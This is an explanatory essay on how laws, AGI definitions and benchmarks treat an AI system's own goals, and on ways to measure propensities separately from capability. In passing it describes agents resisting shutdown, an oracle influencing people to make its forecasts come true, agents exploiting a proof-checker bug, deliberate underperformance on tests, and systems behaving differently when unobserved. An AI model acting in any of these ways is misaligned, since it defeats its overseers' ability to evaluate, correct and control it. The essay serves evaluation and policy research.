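Representative Brad Sherman has proposed a bill that is almost entirely about learned goals. According to his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, the bill focuses on the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than on AI as a tool in human hands. It would fund research and create a programme at NIST to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and the setting of their own goals, and to prevent these.

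Sherman argues that the government has to pay for this work because AI companies have little financial interest in doing it. He consulted Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while developing the bill. Sherman's claim that "virtually no research" addresses the problem is too strong, since companies and the UK AI Security Institute have reported on agents that took unsanctioned actions. But he could still be right that little is spent on it compared with making AI more powerful.

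The items on Sherman's list need different kinds of test. Self-replication is a capability, so a tester can measure whether a system can do it. Ambition and self-preservation are closer to propensities. Self-awareness is a separate matter, because a system could have harmful goals or self-awareness without the other. A programme that spent its money on detecting consciousness could therefore miss the behaviour that worries Sherman.

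Self-preservation is also weak evidence that a system has set its own goal. An agent told to finish a report by morning may resist being switched off because it could not otherwise finish the report. It is then still pursuing the assigned goal, though by means nobody wanted. A tester could check for this by telling the agent that another system will complete the report. If the agent then accepts shutdown, it was probably protecting the task. If it still resists, it becomes more likely that self-preservation is itself a goal.

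The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would track how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office. This capability is easier to measure than a system's likely behaviour, and a government could use the results to anticipate rapid progress. It would still need something like Sherman's programme to learn what the resulting systems were likely to do. Both bills are only proposals.

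### Laws that look to human intent

Some laws depend on the aims of the people who build or use an AI system rather than on the system's own goals. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a 2025 law in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A system's unequal effect on a protected group is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate.

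This approach has practical advantages. Courts have long inferred people's intentions from emails, business plans and testimony, but they have no established way to infer a neural network's. Developers also know that an honest mistake will not break these particular rules. The approach also suits cases of deliberate misuse, such as a company building a chatbot to recruit people for fraud.

It is much less suited to learned goals. Suppose the email assistant has learned to please its users, and agrees with a despairing user who writes that life is not worth living. The developer never aimed to encourage self-harm and may have tried to prevent it. The Texas prohibition would probably not apply, because it depends on a person's aims and the harmful tendency belongs to the system. Other laws, such as those on negligence or defective products, might still apply.

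Recklessness is a lower standard that could cover more such cases. It generally means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. *Reason* objects that the criminal penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill reach reckless violations as well as intentional ones, a serious concern given the bill's broad list of banned characteristics. In a law about harm, the same standard would make a system's tendencies relevant to whether a person was reckless. If the developer's own tests had shown the assistant encouraging despairing users, and the developer released it unchanged, a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone wanted those users harmed.

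## How definitions and tests of general intelligence assign the goal

The bills in Congress that define AGI or superintelligence compare machines with people across "most" tasks, without specifying who picks the tasks. Researchers who define or test general intelligence eventually have to settle this, because they cannot score a system without knowing what counts as success. In almost all of their definitions and tests, somebody other than the system sets the goal, and the system gets no credit for having goals of its own.

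### Legg and Hutter's formula

The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined human intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life, whether that is good grades or a career in basketball, so people are judged by their own goals. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses this definition and nine others into an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Its mathematical version makes the goals part of the environment rather than the agent.

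In their model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, the best guess is two, which is right 64% of the time. The player doesn't know about the bias at first, so a good player has to notice it from the results.

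An agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions;
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that generates observations and rewards;
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1;
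- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$;
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description, so simple environments count most. An agent needs to do well in many environments to get a high score. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess. No program can calculate $K(\mu)$ exactly for every environment, so the formula is a definition of intelligence and not a practical test.

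Two made-up environments show how the formula treats goals. In one, an agent edits a letter and receives reward for removing spelling mistakes. In the other, it receives reward for adding them. Suppose the shortest descriptions of the two environments are 3 and 4 bits long (real ones would be much longer), which gives them weights of $1/8$ and $1/16$. A flexible agent works out what earns reward and collects 0.9 in each. A loyal proofreader always removes mistakes, collecting 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while a saboteur does the reverse. Their scores from these two environments are

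$$\Upsilon_{\text{flexible}} = \tfrac{1}{8}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{16}(0.9) \approx 0.169$$

$$\Upsilon_{\text{loyal}} = \tfrac{1}{8}(1) + \tfrac{1}{16}(0) = 0.125$$

$$\Upsilon_{\text{saboteur}} = \tfrac{1}{8}(0) + \tfrac{1}{16}(1) \approx 0.063$$

The flexible agent ranks first, although it is worse than the loyal agent at removing mistakes and will add them to a letter whenever that earns reward. The loyal agent loses points for sticking to its own aim, and it would get the same score if it did not know how to add mistakes.

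Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having any objective, but they argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. They also admit that putting the reward in the environment is a simplification. In people, the judgement that something is good or bad happens inside the body, as when a hot object causes pain. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on its interpretation of the environment's state. They did not want to give the agent control of its own reward, because a perfect agent would then award itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

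### Definitions based on human work and human abilities

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Work has economic value when someone will pay for it, so employers and customers set most of the goals.

The phrase "highly autonomous" is harder to interpret. If OpenAI means autonomy in the OECD's sense, a system that completes a month-long project without supervision qualifies, even if it never departs from its instructions. Under the stricter test in ISO/IEC 22989, it would also need to be able to change its own domain or goal. The reference to paid work favours the OECD's sense, because most employers want staff to pursue the employer's goals. But some of the best-paid work, such as founding a company or directing a research programme, consists largely of choosing goals.

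Deciding whether a system meets OpenAI's definition also requires evidence about jobs, which general tests of reasoning do not supply. EconoTimes (2026) points out that the puzzle scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not settle whether the model met the economic standard. OpenAI had not reported a result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, leaves autonomy out of a system's score. It grades the system by its performance and by its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. The levels rise from "Emerging" (roughly the level of an unskilled person) to "Competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "Expert" (the 90th percentile), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone).

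A separate scale describes how people use the system, from a tool under full human control, through consultant and collaborator, to a fully autonomous agent. Better performance makes the more autonomous uses possible, but people still choose among them. A company could use a Superhuman system as a tool that answers only when asked, and the system would still be rated Superhuman. Whoever selects the tasks sets the goals, and Morris and colleagues do not give a fixed list of tasks.

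Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do specify what to test. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They divide general intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each, so a system needs full marks in all ten to count as AGI. Their results, which they published in October 2025, are for one model from 2023 and one from 2025:

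| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

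OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the 57% reflects the state of AI in 2025. The zeros for memory storage show why Hendrycks and colleagues tested separate abilities as well as finished work. A model may complete a task despite lacking an ability, for example by rereading a long transcript because it cannot remember last week's conversation.

None of the ten domains concerns what a system wants or chooses to do. Planning is part of on-the-spot reasoning, where it means devising a sequence of actions "to achieve a specific goal", and the tester supplies the goal. A related skill called adaptation gives the system slightly more to discover, because it has to sort items by an unstated rule using only feedback on whether each attempt was right. The tester still chooses the rule. A system that did nothing between questions could therefore score 100%.

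### Question-answering systems

A system like that may be possible at much higher levels of ability. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss "oracles" in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. Oracles answer questions, perhaps better than any human, but do not pursue goals of their own. Genewein and colleagues conclude that high cognitive ability does not strictly require agency, meaning autonomous planning in pursuit of long-term goals. They still expect the most influential systems to be agents, because human supervision is slow and expensive and companies will want less of it.

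Genewein and colleagues base their informal ideas of AGI and of artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the Legg–Hutter score, which measures how much reward an agent collects. The score fits an oracle awkwardly, because an oracle collects no reward by itself. Someone could add a simple loop that queries the oracle at each turn for the action that would bring the most reward, and then carries out that action. The oracle and the loop together would pursue the environment's goal and might score very highly, even though the oracle alone pursued nothing. The score would belong to the combination, so a tester classifying the oracle would have to decide whether the loop counted as part of it.

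Genewein and colleagues also doubt that oracles would avoid the problems that come with goals. An oracle that talks to people in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are text. If its only aim is to predict accurately, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable. Suppose a system forecasts what a diner will order. If she doesn't hear the forecast, she orders soup 60% of the time, so the best forecast is right 60% of the time. If hearing a forecast of soup makes her 80% likely to order it, that forecast is right 80% of the time. A developer who trains the system on how accurate its forecasts are once people have heard them would therefore reward it for influencing those people, though nobody assigned that goal.

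An agent whose goal was knowledge would have the opposite problem with the Legg–Hutter score. Genewein and colleagues describe agents that choose whatever action they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. Such an agent might learn an environment's rules faster than any other agent and then leave the reward uncollected. Although very capable and with a clear goal of its own, it would score well only in environments where investigation happened to earn reward.

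The goals that people assign limit what a test can reveal, even when a system pursues them. *From AGI to ASI* sets the bar for ASI at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody would recognise such a system from mundane tasks. If its owner only asked it to correct job application letters, it would look much like a good email assistant. They consider testing general ability beyond the human level an unsolved problem.

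### Judging claims that AGI has arrived

Because AGI has so many definitions, people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a procedure for handling such disputes. The procedure rates each definition on five criteria for how well it could serve as a public standard. It also audits who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it.

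Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that a definition based on task performance would confirm the claim, but *Levels of AGI*, the ten-domain test and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills would not. Definitions based on economic work could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and people who consider the term AGI too vague to use would refuse to judge it.

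The evidence for these verdicts dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is already out of date. For example, Aguilera Briones cites a best score of 24% in the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% by December 2026. Aguilera Briones also selected and scored the definitions by himself, and he says others need to apply the procedure before it counts as validated.

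Aguilera Briones's audit is still useful for assessing definitions that companies write for themselves. OpenAI wrote its own definition and would benefit commercially from a finding that it had built AGI. He argues that such an interest makes a definition less suitable as a public standard, though not false. He sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement, such as finished tasks, replaced labour or efficient learning. None of his categories is based on the goals a system has.

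### Tests with an assigned goal

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software. The person who writes each task sets the goal, gives the model instructions and decides what counts as success. METR then fits a curve to the model's results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

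Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the model has a 50% chance of success. If $h$ is 27 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 75% of nine-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks.

METR reported on 20 November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A longer horizon shows that a model can pursue an assigned goal through more work, but not what it would do without an assignment. Two models that completed the same tasks would have the same time horizon even if one stopped afterward and the other started a project of its own.

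Paying clients set the goals in the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. AI agents receive real freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

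The index is closer to OpenAI's definition than METR's tasks are, because someone has already paid for the work. It also depends more on interpreting what another person wants. A client who asks an architect for "a bright kitchen" may mean large windows or yellow cupboards, and an agent that draws the wrong one fails, however skilful the drawing. The index does not cover the decision to build a kitchen.

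A system can also pass the check for an assigned goal without achieving the goal. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An automatic count of accepted proofs would have scored the cheating agents higher.

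### A goal for the system to discover

ARC-AGI-3 is unusual because nobody tells the system what to achieve. The benchmark is a collection of small games, each with at least six levels (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and how to win. The designers gave each game a four-character code and kept its informal name private, since a name might give away the goal.

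The designers also tried to rule out success by luck. They ran programs that made up to a million random moves to confirm that random play would not beat any level after the easy first one. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. Thinking between actions does not count toward the score, so a system that studies the grid carefully can outscore one that tries everything.

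The ARC Prize Foundation lists goal-setting as one of four parts of the intelligence it wants to test, along with exploration, modelling, and planning and execution. It describes goal-setting as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without instructions, partly from the agent's "own intrinsic drive". The games don't require a system to choose its own goals, though, because each level ends when the player meets a condition that the designer fixed in advance. A system that chose to spend the game arranging blocks in symmetrical patterns would have set a goal and reached it, but it would get a low score unless the designer's condition was symmetry.

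ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how well a system infers somebody else's goal from very little evidence. This skill is valuable because an assistant often has to work out what its user wants. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) later describes goal-setting as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards", which matches the games better.

AI scores have risen quickly. People could solve every game in the foundation's tests, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with another harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that by December its successor, GPT-6.2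 Astra, had reached 100% with the second kind of harness.

Smaller systems have also improved. The winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, where systems run offline on limited hardware, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open-source language model and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions. They recorded the guesses they had confirmed or ruled out in files that they could consult later in the game.

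The choice of harness can make a capable model look incapable. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored three times as high once the harness kept the model's reasoning and compressed its history. With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. In the terms of the first section, the harness is an affordance, and the low scores measured what the model could do without those settings.

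Journalists have read the gap the other way. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasises the difference between Astra's two results and notes that ARC Prize revised five of its figures after publishing them. The headline is too strong, because ARC Prize says the second harness helped Astra reuse its own earlier work and did not tell it how to win. A person who forgot most of her reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, and if she remembered it and won, few people would give her memory the credit. But a buyer whose own software discards the model's reasoning should expect a result closer to the lower score.

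### What a low score can hide

A system can fail a test because it lacks the ability, because it has misread the goal, or because it is not trying to reach it. Let $u$ be the share of tasks in which a system works out the intended goal, $a$ the share of those in which it pursues that goal, and $c$ the share of those attempts that succeed. Its score is then

$$S = u \times a \times c$$

Three very different systems can get the same result:

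| System | Works out the goal ($u$) | Pursues it ($a$) | Succeeds ($c$) | Score ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Confused | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Unwilling | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

A tester can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the tester stated the winning condition in a game like those in ARC-AGI-3, the confused system's score would rise to 100%, and the other two would stay at 30%. More practice or better tools might help the unable system. The unwilling system might do better if the tester reworded the request or tested a version that the developer had not trained to refuse.

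Deliberate failure is harder to detect than refusal. Legg and Hutter remark that an agent acting at random would have the lowest intelligence, except for agents that actively try to perform badly. A score well below chance therefore suggests deliberate failure. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right on average. A system that gets only five right has almost certainly identified many of the correct answers and avoided them, since the chance of doing so badly by guessing is less than one in a million. A cleverer system would aim for 25, and testers could not distinguish its score from that of a system that knew nothing.

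The cause of a low score matters most when someone uses the score as reassurance. If a system scored low because it misunderstood the task, developers can quickly fix that by improving the instructions. Changing the harness can have a similar effect, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that took the March 2026 ARC-AGI-3 scores as proof that AI could not infer hidden goals would have been badly wrong within six months.

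High scores are less ambiguous on this point, because a system that succeeds reliably, without cheating or having memorised the answers, must have worked out the goal and pursued it during the test. It might still not pursue the same goal elsewhere, for instance when it believes nobody is checking.

### Whether a score should include the system's own aims

The definitions and tests differ mainly in how a system learns what its goal is:

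| Definition or test | Who or what sets the goal | How the system learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter score | The environment | From rewards |
| OpenAI's definition | Mostly employers and customers | Not specified |
| *Levels of AGI* | Whoever selects the tasks | Not specified |
| *A Definition of AGI* | The tester | From questions, or from feedback in adaptation tasks |
| METR's time horizon | The task writer | From written instructions |
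| Remote Labor Index | A paying client | From a project brief |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The game's designer | By exploring |

To compare systems, testers need to give them all the same goals. If each system could choose the goal it was judged by, it could most easily get full marks by choosing a trivial one. A program that aimed only to print the letter A would succeed every time and would tie with a system that cured a disease. This is a more ordinary version of Legg and Hutter's worry about agents that set their own reward.

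A definition that leaves out goals can also cover systems that have none. An oracle with no goals that answered every scientific question correctly would be one of the most important machines ever built, and it would be strange for a definition of intelligence to exclude it. Testers can also check whether a system succeeds at a task much more easily than they can establish its ultimate goals.

A prominent test that gave extra points to systems that set their own goals would also encourage companies to build such systems, because AI companies compete on well-known benchmarks and adjust their training to do better on them. Genewein and colleagues warn that agents with less human feedback rely more on internal objectives, which increases the risk that they pursue unintended goals.

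The opposing argument starts from the word "autonomous", which OpenAI includes in its definition. The ARC Prize Foundation calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy". People who run organisations spend much of their time deciding which problems deserve attention. A test that supplies a fully specified task doesn't measure this ability, so a system could top every such test and still be unable to run a laboratory unless someone chose its projects. On this view, scores on these tests overstate how much human work the system can do.

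Whether this objection succeeds depends on what autonomy means. Testers can measure autonomy in the OECD's sense by assigning a goal and, for instance, counting how often a system needs help during a long project. They do not need to know whether the system has aims of its own. A test with a fixed goal cannot measure autonomy in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989, because a system that dropped its assigned goal for a better one would fail.

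Making a task very broad lets an agent choose among narrower goals, but the tester still assigns the overall goal. Suppose a tester gives each of three agents $10,000 and asks it to improve life in a small town. One repairs the playground, another pays for a doctor's weekly visits, and the third buys computing power for itself. A panel of residents could rank the results, but it would be judging how well each agent served the residents, which is the goal the tester assigned. Repairing the playground and paying for the doctor are steps towards that goal.

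This kind of test would be worth running because it covers judgement about priorities, which METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index mostly leave to people. It would still measure competence at a broad assigned goal. The tester would have to record what each agent did as well as how the panel ranked it. An agent that scored badly because its goal was to get computing power needs a different response from one that scored badly because it hired an incompetent doctor.

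A definition of intelligence can reasonably leave out a system's own aims, provided that nobody treats the score as a measure of autonomy in the stronger sense. Morris and colleagues come closest to this by grading performance and describing autonomy on a separate scale. However, that scale describes how much people hand over to the system, and a system can quietly replace its assigned goal at almost any level. Testers would need to record separately how often a system departs from its assignment and what it does when it departs. If that record were added to the intelligence score, a gain in skill could hide a growing tendency to ignore instructions.

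## Measuring what a model tends to do apart from what it can do

To measure a model's tendencies separately from its skill, a tester has to keep differences in one from affecting the measurement of the other. Researchers have used questions so easy that skill hardly matters, compared a model's work on a whole task with its work on the parts, and scored wrong answers differently from admissions of ignorance. Each method works to some extent, but a measured tendency can change when someone rewrites the instructions, retrains the model or makes it obvious that the model is taking a test.

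### A scale with an ideal range

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare people who have answered different questions. In its standard form, the probability that a system answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the system's capability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ controls how sharply the probability rises. A system whose capability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If $a = 1$, the chance is 73% for a system one point above the difficulty and 95% for a system three points above it. On this curve, more capability always helps.

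A propensity needs a curve that falls on both sides, because a system can have too much or too little of it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and let $\theta$ stand for the system's propensity:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u - b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

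The denominator makes success certain in the middle of the range. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ steepens the curve for narrow ranges, which keeps the probability close to 50% at each limit.

For the earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles for more money, the researchers set the limits at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With $a = 1$, the formula gives a system at −1 a 100% chance of picking the best option, compared with about 54% for a system at 1 and 17% for a more risk-averse system at 2.

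The width of the range depends on how strong a bias would have to be to cause a mistake. Suppose a system biased toward red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger bias would cause the mistake.

As the upper limit approaches infinity, the second factor approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the capability curve. Capability is therefore the special case in which a system cannot have too much. Some harmful tendencies have only an upper limit. For example, an assistant can hardly be too reluctant to open files it has no authority to read. Persistence has both limits, because an agent with too little gives up at the first error message and one with too much carries on after its user tells it to stop.

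### How much the propensities add

The study covers four tendencies: preferring red or blue, seeking or avoiding risk, preferring company or solitude, and "ultracrepidarianism" (offering answers on matters one knows nothing about). For each, the researchers wrote roughly 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a model would rarely fail through lack of skill. Each question had three options. Two appealed to opposite biases, and the third was a poor choice for either. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then used a written guide to estimate each question's limits.

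Twelve language models answered the questions, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and several smaller open models. Each answered under seven system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), which ranged from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other, and once with no system prompt. In most cases the estimated propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. For instructions about introversion, however, the correlation was only 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for a model from Nvidia.

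The models also differed when nobody pushed them. Meta's Llama 3.2 had an estimated risk aversion of −2.79, which indicates extreme recklessness. By the formula above, it would pick the best of the three money options about 63% of the time.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then checked whether this information helps to predict mistakes on other material. They used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half had no answer in the passage, so a model that tends to answer regardless would get them wrong. For each model, they trained a statistical predictor of which questions the model would get right. One version used each question's demands on 18 capabilities, and other versions also used its demands on one or all four propensities.

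The measure of accuracy here is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The averages across models were:

| System prompt | Capabilities only | Plus ultracrepidarianism | Plus all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcautious | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
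| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Overconfident | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing tests, including the SAT and the LSAT, none of which was designed to measure propensities. On tests the predictor had not trained on, adding propensities improved its score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. When it had trained on other questions from the same tests, the improvement was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Propensities therefore seem most useful for predicting how a model will do on material new to the predictor, which is usually what a buyer or regulator needs.

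The results provide less evidence about dangerous tendencies. The predictors received information about what each question demanded, but had to infer each model's tendencies from its right and wrong answers. The researchers had also prompted the models to show most of the strong tendencies in the study. A scale that detects prompted recklessness may not detect a learned goal that nobody asked for and that appears only in rare situations.

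### Effort towards an assigned goal

Persistence is harder to test with easy questions, because a system shows it by working hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study led by Google DeepMind, measured it by comparing what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by using its skills fully. They call the result goal-directedness:

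$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the average result on a task. "Random" refers to a system that acts at random, and "full" to one that has the same skills as the model and uses them fully. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its skills allowed, even if it did not solve the task perfectly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

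The tasks take place in a simulated world of toy blocks. In the simplest, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure any block any number of times, but the readings are noisy. For a 10 cm block, the typical error is 1 cm. Averaging 25 readings would reduce it to 0.2 cm, so a model pursuing this goal has a reason to keep measuring.

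The researchers tested how well a model can measure with a separate task that only required it to state the height of one block. They recorded its errors, then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower by a builder that had the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulation shows that a model's measuring skill is good enough for 17.3 cm, but its towers average 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is

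$$\frac{16.8 - 15}{17.3 - 15} \approx 0.78$$

In a second task, the model must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which mostly requires thought. In a third, it must build those towers while the program sometimes replaces its action with a random one or shows it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

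The score measured more than skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower when it had nothing else to do, yet it did no better than other models when building was part of a longer job. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly in the same order on a further test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling, which suggests a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it close to full use of its skills.

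The method assumes that models try hard at the small tasks. Suppose the tower-builder in the example had also been careless when it measured single blocks, so that the simulation predicted towers of only 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness would then be 1, and it would look like an unskilled model doing its best. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but argue that small tasks need less motivation. They also point out that the models performed worse on the larger tasks, and that longer text alone did not explain the drop. This is a good reply for ordinary carelessness, but it would not work for a model that deliberately held back on every task.

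The study also measures only effort towards the goal in the instructions. A developer may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which would compete with an instruction to measure carefully. A low score could therefore reflect a different goal or a lack of effort.

A high score is not always desirable. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical rules require people to pursue a goal only partially. For example, people may make money, but not by fraud. They also warn that developers could use the measure as a training target and so produce more single-minded agents.

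### Looking inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to a system's goals, because consistent failure may come from a lack of skill, and a system with unwanted goals may behave well when that serves them. They studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, as it moved through simple mazes towards a marked square.

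The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. One would expect these results from a model that is heading for the square but sometimes loses its way.

The mazes that contained a key were more revealing. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key and reached its destination every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the destination 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. A benchmark that reported only the success rate would show a small drop in skill, but not the attraction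 to keys that probably caused it.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and its destination, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. When the model took a wrong turn, the researchers could check whether the turn made sense given where its map placed the destination, which helps to separate confusion from a lack of effort.

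This is promising but still far from reading a hidden goal, because the researchers already knew the destination and what to look for. A probe also shows only that information is present, and further experiments would be needed to show that the model acts on it.

### Guessing and knowing

The clearest public example of the separation is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which concerns a much more ordinary tendency. It measures how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

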